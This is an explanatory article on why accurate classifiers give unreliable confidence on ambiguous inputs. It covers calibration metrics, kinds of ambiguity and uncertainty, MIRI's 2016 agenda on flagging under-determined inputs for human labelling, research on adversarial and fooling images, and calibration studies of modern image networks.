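# Why accurate machine learning classifiers give unreliable confidence on ambiguous inputs

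## What are calibration and ambiguity in a classifier?

A classifier is a machine learning model that learns from examples that people have labelled to assign an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers also give each class a probability, and users treat the largest one as a guide to how much to trust the answer. A hospital might act on a diagnosis with a probability of 98% but send one with 60% to a doctor. This is safe only if about 98 in 100 of the diagnoses given 98% are right. A classifier can be very accurate overall and still give probabilities that don't match how often it is right, particularly on inputs whose correct class is uncertain.

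### From scores to probabilities

A neural network classifier first computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The scores can be any numbers, including negative ones. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes computes the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for a photograph. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, about 11.21, gives probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox. The classifier picks "cat", and its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.66.

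Doubling all three scores gives 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02. The answer is still "cat", but the confidence has risen by twenty percentage points. Scaling all the scores therefore changes confidence without changing accuracy. The probabilities always add up to one across the listed classes. Given a photograph of a teapot, the classifier would divide all the probability among cat, dog and fox, because the formula doesn't include "none of these" or "cannot tell" unless a designer adds it.

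### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right. Calibration is the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

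The definition applies to groups of predictions. A single prediction at 0.7 is either right or wrong, so it is always off by 0.3 or 0.7, as Lane notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Weather forecasters used this idea long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by stated probability and counts how often rain followed. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

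A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the classifier's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The usual way to condense the diagram into one number is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each:

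$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose that 150 of 200 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9, and 120 of them are right, which is an accuracy of 0.8. The other 50 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.6, and 30 are right, which is an accuracy of 0.6. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.075. Because the ECE is an average, it can be small even when a small group of inputs has a large gap.

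A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Lane points out that if 60% of the examples in a data set belong to one class, a classifier that assigns that class a probability of 60% for every input has an ECE of zero. It reports only the base rate, so it cannot separate one case from another. It lacks resolution, which is the degree to which outcomes differ between inputs that receive different probabilities. Conversely, a classifier that always picks the right class with a confidence of 0.6 has an accuracy of 100% but an ECE of 0.4.

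The definition given by Guo and colleagues also covers only the top class. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and contrast it with a stronger requirement, that the whole list of probabilities should match the observed frequencies. The difference matters when an input is unclear, because a classifier may be correct on 60% of the photographs it labels "cat" with probability 0.6 and still give the remaining 0.4 to "fox" when the real alternative is "dog".

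### Proper scoring rules

ECE ignores resolution and accuracy ignores confidence, so neither is a good target for training. Developers normally use a scoring rule, which takes the stated probabilities and the actual outcome for one input and returns a penalty. The two best-known are log loss and the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

$$\text{log loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log s_k \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (s_k - y_k)^2$$

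Here $s_k$ is the stated probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones, and strictly proper if all other probabilities give a higher expected value. Both rules are strictly proper.

Silva Filho and colleagues explain that log loss favors the correct probabilities on average over many inputs. The loss on a single input depends only on the probability given to the true class. If the first class is the true one, the predictions [0.8, 0.2, 0.0] and [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] therefore have the same loss. But suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to the first class 80% of the time and to the second class 20% of the time. With natural logarithms, the average loss is then 0.50 for the first prediction, 0.64 for the second, and 0.93 for an overconfident [0.99, 0.01,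 0.0]. All three predictions pick the same class and so have the same accuracy, even though only the first matches these frequencies.

A proper score also distinguishes a forecaster that always states the base rate from a better one. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always states 50% has an average Brier score of 0.50. A second classifier states either 80% or 20%, matches the actual rates, and scores 0.32. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the difference of 0.18 is the second classifier's resolution.

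A calibrated classifier can still give the wrong probabilities for an individual input. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a set of ten inputs, six of which receive the same predicted probabilities, [0.6, 0.2, 0.2]. The true probabilities are [0.5, 0.5, 0] for two of the six and [0, 0.5, 0.5] for the other four. The average Brier score over all ten inputs is 0.71, of which miscalibration accounts for 0.19. Replacing the predicted probabilities with the actual class frequencies in each group of inputs that share a prediction removes that part. For these six, the frequencies are [0.17, 0.50, 0.33]. The classifier is then calibrated, but its probabilities are still wrong for all six inputs because its scores do not distinguish the two kinds.

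### Three kinds of ambiguity

An input can be ambiguous because its content is unclear, because the training data lacked relevant information, or because a user left something unsaid. These kinds of ambiguity have little in common and call for different responses.

A label is ambiguous when the input does not contain enough information to determine it. For example, six people out of ten might call the animal in a blurred photograph a cat and four might call it a dog, even though none of them has overlooked anything. Labels are also ambiguous when identical inputs lead to different outcomes, as when two patients with the same test results recover differently. For the photograph, a classifier should give a probability of 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to dog. A confidence of 0.99 in "cat" would be too high, even though most people would choose that label.

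This definition of the correct probability appears in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It is the text of a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor, who then worked at MIRI. In one example, the true answer for an image is the chance that a human would label it a cat, like the bias of a weighted coin. Asking more people about the blurred photograph would measure that chance more precisely, but it wouldn't make the photograph clearer.

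**Inductive ambiguity.** The same talk, which presented a research agenda that MIRI published in 2016, describes a classifier that is trained only on images of house cats and dogs and then receives a picture of a wild cat. People who know the animal agree that it is a cat, and the picture may be sharp, but several rules fit the training data. House cats have slit pupils and dogs have round ones, so a rule about pupils could sort every training image correctly, and so could a rule about the shape of the face. A lion has round pupils and a cat's face, so the two rules classify it differently, and nothing in the training set favours either rule.

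An even split of probability would be a poor response here because it would suggest that informed people disagree. MIRI proposes that the classifier flag the image as ambiguous so that a person can label it. The label also helps the classifier with later images of lions, because it rules out one interpretation of the earlier data. A single list of softmax probabilities cannot show whether an input is ambiguous in this way, since 0.5 and 0.5 could mean either that the two labels really are equally likely or that the classifier has no basis for an answer.

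A language model is also a classifier of a kind, since it applies a softmax to scores for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary to choose the next one. Its inputs are often requests, which may be underspecified, meaning that they leave out something only the user can supply. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned both facts still cannot tell which film the user means, so it should ask for clarification.

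Tang and colleagues require a clarified version of a question to have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a valid answer to the original. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film meets the first condition but not the second. They also distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model can produce. A model whose training covered only the 2016 film cannot produce a second answer, even though the question is still incomplete. Whether to ask for clarification therefore depends partly on the model.

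Ambiguous questions are common. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, contain such ambiguities.

An underspecified question differs from a clear question with several acceptable answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) illustrates the second kind with a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. The user doesn't need to clarify anything, since any desert animal is acceptable, but the model's probability is spread over many candidates. A method that treats every such spread as uncertainty would label a good answer uncertain.

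### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An older and more common division in machine learning is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain it with two questions. Will a coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means that it comes from chance and no available information can reduce it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced, in this case by checking a dictionary.

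A standard formula divides the total in the same way. It uses entropy, written $H$, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H(Y \mid \theta)\bigr] + I(Y; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the models that remain plausible after training. The first term on the right is the spread within each model's prediction, averaged over the models, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the mutual information, measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model is correct, and represents epistemic uncertainty. If two models remain and both give the blurred photograph a 50% chance of being a cat, all the uncertainty is in the first term. If one is certain that the lion is a cat and the other is certain that it is not, the average prediction is still 50%, but all the uncertainty is in the second term.

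Label ambiguity therefore looks aleatoric, and inductive ambiguity looks epistemic. The match is only approximate, because "reducible" can mean several things. Label ambiguity is irreducible only while the input stays the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the classifier receives one measurement per input but separate cleanly when it receives two. A sharper photograph of the animal at dusk would also remove the ambiguity.

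Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more training data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the mutual-information measure. In the proof, every training example comes from one region of inputs, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, which has no training examples, a hidden bit determines the label. Adding more examples from the first region leaves the uncertainty about the second at exactly one bit, and the mutual-information measure counts all of it as epistemic. A single labelled example from the second region removes it. Young therefore replaces the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from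 another source would reduce.

The proof describes an extreme case, since pictures of house cats do carry some information about lions. But the result changes gradually in less extreme cases. If a small share of the training data comes from the missing region, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that share. When wild cats are one image in a million, asking for a label on the wild cat at hand is much faster than collecting more images in the usual way.

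The underspecified question is the hardest case to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. More training data would not supply the missing fact, which only the user knows, and by that standard the uncertainty is aleatoric. But one follow-up question removes it, which would make it epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that it is neither, and that it cannot be "trained away", since even a model with perfect knowledge would face it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) finds this contradiction in earlier research, which classed ambiguity in questions as aleatoric but proposed reducing it by asking the user. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), such confusion arises because two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers need to describe.

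Even in ordinary classification, researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. If only two models remain and they contradict each other completely, as with the lion, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined by disagreement but close to its minimum when defined by how many models are left. In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. They still consider the distinction useful during training, especially for choosing which inputs to have labelled, provided that researchers state which definition they are using and what they want the estimate for.

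## What did Taylor and co-authors argue in 2016?

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, described eight research problems whose solutions would help future AI systems act as their operators intend. The first, inductive ambiguity identification, is how to train a system to detect and report inputs whose classification is "highly under-determined from the training data". The four authors worked at MIRI and had in mind systems far more capable than those of 2016.

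The problem comes from an earlier MIRI agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how a system could find the dimensions that its training data neglect. They wanted the system to ask its operators about cases that each resembled a training example but differed along one neglected dimension. The problem affects all machine learning, but they considered it especially important for systems that learn what people value.

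### From learned values to asking for help

What people want is hard to write down because human values are complex and depend on context. Taylor and colleagues therefore expect that programmers will have to train systems on examples instead of writing rules. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares this to recognizing cats in video. Programmers can train a classifier to recognize a cat even though nobody can write a reliable rule for what one looks like.

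But examples leave some cases open. Soares imagines a training set that gives high ratings to scenes of happy people and low ratings to scenes of suffering. A system trained on it might learn to value anything human-shaped that appears happy, and build animatronic dolls that imitate happiness. That rule fits the data as well as the intended one, because nobody included a doll with a low rating. Adding examples would help only if someone thought to include the missing kind.

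Taylor and colleagues conclude that a safe system must recognize when it has too little experience to make a critical decision, and consult a person. It should ask only when necessary, since a system that asked about everything would be useless. Soares describes a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the happy figures need brains.

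This last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a system can't put its questions in a sensible order without some idea of what people care about, which is what it is trying to learn. Soares replies that a rough idea may be enough, since it takes little knowledge of psychology to work out that people care more about brains than breezes. He leaves open how to make a system use that knowledge correctly.

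Any system that learns from a limited set of examples will encounter open cases. Taylor and colleagues cite a well-known story and two experimental papers as evidence on whether existing classifiers detect them.

### The tank parable

In the story, the US Army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It worked so well with so little training data that the researchers became suspicious. They found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one. The network had learned to separate bright images from dark ones. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would detect that its training data lacked Soviet tanks on cloudy days and query the user about such cases.

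The incident probably never happened. Taylor and colleagues call it a parable and cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the network in that article was meant to detect tanks hidden in woods, not to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. As Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the Dreyfuses call the story a "legend" and give no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeats it almost word for word in a 1992 book but leaves out the word "legend". Soares also retells the story, with the weather reversed.

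The pseudonymous writer Gwern collected many versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ in the decade, the terrain, the number of photographs and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. Gwern traces the story to the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who described its origin in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky. About fifty years earlier, Fredkin had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, and had suggested from the audience that the network was only telling sunny pictures from cloudy ones. Gwern found no evidence that anyone confirmed this. The speaker may have been presenting work by Kanal and Randall, who published a 1964 paper on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that their method worked well, and an early report on the project describes a processing step that removes overall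 brightness.

Taylor and colleagues add a similar case in a footnote, which they heard from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. His team had made the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was telling the types apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the tank story is true, but the story may exaggerate the danger. Gwern considers the same failure unlikely in a modern image classifier, because developers routinely vary the brightness of training images and start from networks already trained to recognize many kinds of objects. Milder failures do occur, and Gwern cites a 2011 experiment in which a classifier was trained to recognize cars in one collection of photographs. Its accuracy fell from 57% on that collection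 to 36% on another. The tank story also doesn't include the network's confidence, so it illustrates that training data can fit more than one rule, but not that a classifier is overconfident as a result.

### The evidence for overconfidence

For that claim, Taylor and colleagues write that neural networks are "notoriously overconfident in their classifications" and cite two papers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, studied images that they had altered slightly in order to cause errors. They computed each altered image $\tilde{x}$ from an original $x$ with the formula

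$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, and the method shifts every pixel by the same amount, $\epsilon$, in the direction that increases it.

Small shifts can have a large effect because they add up. If a classifier's scores are weighted sums of pixels, a score changes by $\epsilon$ times the average size of the weights times the number of pixels. For an image with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, the score changes by 19.6. The softmax function turns a gap of that size into near certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums to have the same weakness.

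They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.25. People can still read the altered digits easily. One network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although networks of its type misread about 1% of ordinary test digits. Training on altered images reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

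Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a network on 10,000 images of random noise. It should have spread the probability almost evenly over the ten digits, but it gave one digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those images. A radial basis function network, which gives high probabilities only near patterns it has learned, made no such errors on noise. On altered digits it was wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence when wrong was only 1.2%. High confidence on strange inputs is therefore not inevitable, although radial basis function networks generalize poorly.

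The other paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), studied images that show nothing recognizable. It generated them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to images and keeps those that receive the highest confidence for each class. After fewer than 50 rounds, a digit classifier with a 0.94% error rate assigned meaningless images to every digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

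The results were weaker for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though images for 45 classes reached 99%. When it generated regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained both networks with an extra class for fooling images. The ImageNet network's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but retraining did not help the digit network, even after 15 repetitions.

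Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, while the training examples occupy only a small part of that space. The classifier assigns high confidence to an image far from any boundary between classes, even if the image is also far from every training example.

The images in these papers differ from ordinary ambiguous inputs because they have clear correct answers. People can read the altered digits, and the noise shows no digit. Most of the images in both papers also came from a search for errors or high confidence, so the percentages don't show how often a classifier in normal use is confidently wrong. The papers do support the narrower claim that a network's confidence need not fall as inputs become less like its training data, which matters for inductive ambiguity. Neither experiment tested much milder cases,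 such as a picture of a lion given to a classifier trained on house cats and dogs.

### Zero significant mistakes

Taylor and colleagues want guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." This would allow errors early on and harmless ones later. They acknowledge that such guarantees may seem extreme in ordinary uses of machine learning, but consider them essential where a small mistake could be catastrophic.

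This standard is much stricter than calibration. In a million answers, a perfectly calibrated classifier makes about 50,000 mistakes at 95% confidence and still makes about 100 at 99.99%.

Comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of asking makes the difference precise. Suppose that a mistake costs $C_m$, asking a person costs $C_a$, and a calibrated classifier has confidence $p$. Answering has a lower expected cost than asking when

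$$(1-p)\,C_m < C_a, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_m}.$$

If the penalty for a mistake is 20 times the penalty for asking a question, the classifier should answer when its confidence is above 95%. As the penalty for a mistake grows, this threshold approaches 100%. Taylor and colleagues name one precedent for their standard, a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), in which a learner may decline to answer but must never answer wrongly. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case in which the penalty is infinite for a mistake and finite for declining. With those penalties, the learner should decline whenever there is any chance of error.

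Such caution can keep a learner from answering for a very long time. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers a learner that must find a single positive case among all combinations of $n$ yes-or-no features. In the worst case, no answer is certain until the learner has seen $2^n - 1$ examples, which is more than a million for 20 features, even though always guessing "negative" would lead to only one mistake.

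### The methods they surveyed

Taylor and colleagues reviewed four families of methods for identifying ambiguous inputs and found an obstacle in each.

| Method | How it could reveal ambiguity | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian classifiers | They keep a range of possible parameters, whose predictions differ where the data say little | The model must include the right variables, which is difficult in practice |
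| Active learning | The learner requests labels that rule out some of the remaining hypotheses | Guarantees usually assume very simple hypotheses, or new inputs from a distribution available during training |
| Conformal prediction | It outputs a set of labels, usually more than one for an ambiguous input | A set that contains the true label 95% of the time still allows too many errors |
| KWIK learning | The learner answers only if all plausible hypotheses agree | One of the hypotheses must be correct, and efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses |

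The tank story shows why the choice of variables and hypotheses matters. A Bayesian classifier with a variable for the relevance of light would become uncertain about an American tank in bright sunshine. An active learner could request a label for the same picture, and the answer would eliminate the brightness rule. But a learner that considered only brightness might ask about pictures of medium brightness. It would learn exactly where to separate bright from dark and never discover that the user meant something else.

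Guarantees can also fail when people change their behavior in response to the classifier. Taylor and colleagues imagine that the Soviets learn about the system and disguise their tanks as American ones. Spammers already adapt their messages to spam filters. The new inputs no longer resemble the training data, so guarantees that depend on that resemblance don't apply.

The objection to conformal prediction depends partly on the strict standard. A user who can tolerate one error in twenty would find conformal prediction's guarantee useful, if its assumptions about the data hold. A lower standard would not fix the problem with Bayesian classifiers and KWIK learning, which can both fail when none of the rules they consider is right.

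In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor describes an attempt to weaken that last requirement. The system begins with a probability $Q(f)$ for each possible rule $f$. A better set of starting probabilities, $P$, exists but is unknown. She assumes that

$$Q(f) \geq \frac{1}{k}\,P(f) \quad \text{for every } f.$$

With $k = 100$, the system must assign a probability of at least 0.2% to a rule that should get 20%. The system can therefore be badly wrong about which rules are likely, but it cannot rule out any that deserve serious consideration. Taylor reported promising early results in some settings, including one where the system learns from a stream of labelled examples, but the work was unfinished. In a later personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, she wrote that she had stopped working on the agenda's problems.

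### Distribution shift in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), another agenda from that year, approaches the problem through changes in the data and calls it robustness to distributional change. Amodei and colleagues want a model trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. Some of them had trained speech recognizers on clean recordings and found that they made many errors on noisy speech, often with high confidence. They warn that a medical classifier could be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks it.

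Taylor and colleagues consider the underlying technical challenge to be the same. But the two descriptions don't always apply to the same cases, because a change in the data doesn't always make the correct answer unclear. If a new batch of photographs contains more cats and fewer dogs, the old rule for telling them apart still works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which still uses the category from Amodei and colleagues, also notes that a difference between distributions does not establish that a system will fail. Inputs can also look familiar when their relationship to the correct labels has changed.

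The agendas also have different measures of success. Amodei and colleagues propose training a speech recognizer on a standard data set and testing whether it stays well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, even if it makes more errors there. That goal is less demanding than zero significant mistakes, and researchers can test it directly. They also point out that a system may have no time to ask for help in an emergency, and that it may be unclear which question to ask when the output is complex. Their alternatives include taking cautious default actions and gathering more information, for example by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room.

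### Which kind of ambiguity the argument concerns

Taylor's talk describes ambiguity as not knowing which model is correct. The kind of KWIK learner she presents compares the models that have fit the data so far. For a new image, each model gives a probability that a person would label it a cat. If the models differ by more than a fixed tolerance, the learner requests a label. Otherwise it outputs a probability, which counts as a mistake only if it differs from the true probability by more than the tolerance.

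By this definition, the blurred photograph that six people in ten would call a cat may not be ambiguous. If every remaining model gives it a probability of about 0.6, the learner can output 0.6 without making a mistake. The lion is ambiguous because the remaining models disagree about it, so the learner requests a label.

The 2016 argument is therefore about inductive ambiguity, and evidence about label ambiguity is only partly relevant to it. A network that gives the blurred photograph a 99% chance of being a cat has made a mistake in Taylor's sense, and operators could not rely on its probabilities to decide when to step in. But its training data may have included many blurred photographs, so the error wouldn't show whether it can detect a gap in those data. A network's probabilities could also match human disagreement on every blurred photograph, and the network could still classify a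 lion as a dog with complete confidence.

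## How well calibrated are accurate classifiers, and what does the average hide?

The experiments that Taylor and colleagues cited do not show how confidence compares with accuracy on ordinary inputs, but researchers have measured this on a large scale since 2017. The deep networks of 2017 were overconfident on average. Some newer ones are underconfident, and whether a network is overconfident or underconfident also depends on the kind of images it classifies.

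### The record since 2017

Guo and colleagues measured the ECE of 19 combinations of network and data set, and most values were between 0.04 and 0.10. Their clearest comparison used CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, had an ECE of 0.049, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.165. On ImageNet, a ResNet and a DenseNet had ECEs of 0.055 and 0.063.

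Only two data sets, one of house numbers and one of Reuters news articles, gave calibration errors below 0.01. The networks misclassified 2% of the house numbers and 3% of the articles, which left little room for overconfidence. Research from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks, so Guo and colleagues concluded that calibration had worsened as accuracy improved.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families to see whether that trend had continued. The image networks of 2017 were convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters that respond to local patterns. Two newer families without convolutions, Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were both highly accurate and among the best calibrated, even before any correction. A large ViT that misclassified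 11.8% of ImageNet photographs had an ECE of 0.017, and a smaller one that misclassified 19.4% had an ECE of 0.010. Larger models in a family still tended to be slightly worse calibrated.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) with three more accurate ones from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while a ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. As in 2017, the more accurate model was worse calibrated, but this time it was underconfident. If it was underconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 76.8%, 9.4 points below its accuracy.

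Hekler and colleagues also tested the models under distribution shift, using 95 sets of ImageNet photographs with added fog, blur and other corruptions, and two collections of new photographs. ImageNet-V2 follows ImageNet's original collection procedure, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet gets wrong. As the corruptions became more severe, ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones, even though the newer models' error rates increased. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, calibration became much worse for the older models but changed little for the newer ones.

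The lower ECE doesn't mean that the newer models are better at detecting unfamiliar images. Under shift, accuracy usually falls further than confidence, which can reduce the calibration error of a model that was underconfident to begin with. Suppose that ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by 10 points, to 76.2%, and its average confidence by only 4 points, to 72.8%. The gap would shrink from 9.4 points to 3.4. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, an underconfident family, and described such models as "simply biased towards a high level of distribution shift". After they corrected each model's average confidence on ordinary photographs, calibration error rose with the severity of the corruption in every family.

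The finding also depends on the images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were then more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error for every design, including the newer ones. They suggest that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training on vast numbers of similar photographs rather than from the design, though they did not test the causes separately.

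Satellite images give a more severe example. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, with a simple classifier trained on top of each. On two collections of clear color images, the average ECE was 0.023 for encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures and 0.024 for general-purpose ones. Under heavy simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25, respectively. At the highest cloud severity, average accuracy was 15%, yet the models remained overconfident. Some of these images may have become ambiguous like the blurred photograph, since thick cloud can hide the features that determine the label.

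| Study | Model | Images | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 0.055 |
| Minderer and colleagues | Large ViT | ImageNet | 0.017 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ViT | ImageNet | 0.038 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 0.094 |
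| Lehmann and colleagues | Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images | Clear satellite and aerial images | 0.023 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images | The same images under heavy cloud | 0.44 |

The studies calculated ECE in different ways, so small differences between their results mean little. But the direction of the error clearly varies, so it is no longer true in general that neural networks are overconfident on average, though that was a fair summary in 2017. A developer has to measure a particular model's calibration on the kind of data it will be used on.

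### How errors cancel in an average

Even a careful measurement of the average says little about ambiguous inputs. Suppose that a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are clear and 100 are ambiguous:

| Inputs | Number | Confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 95% | 891 | 99% | −4 points |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 96% | 60 | 60% | +36 points |
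| All | 1,000 | 95.1% | 951 | 95.1% | 0 |

The classifier is slightly underconfident on the clear inputs and extremely overconfident on the ambiguous ones. Because there are nine times as many clear inputs, the two errors cancel exactly in the average. With the 15 equal-width bins that Guo and colleagues used, the top bin runs from 93.3% to 100% and contains every prediction, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

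Relying on this classifier would be dangerous. The ambiguous inputs make up a tenth of the total but account for 40 of the 49 errors. A user who accepted answers with at least 96% confidence and checked the rest would accept the answers to all the ambiguous inputs and check only the answers to the clear ones.

Using 20 bins would help here because a boundary happens to fall at 95%, which separates the two groups. The ECE becomes 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the classifier had given the ambiguous inputs 95% confidence too, no number of bins could separate the two groups. The average confidence would be 95.0%, the accuracy 95.1% and the ECE 0.001.

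Narrow bins also show calibration error that isn't real, because each contains fewer predictions. A perfectly calibrated classifier with a confidence of 90% will, by chance, show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.07 in a bin of ten predictions, but only about 0.008 in a bin of 1,000. Minderer and colleagues found that, because of this effect, the more accurate models in one family appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

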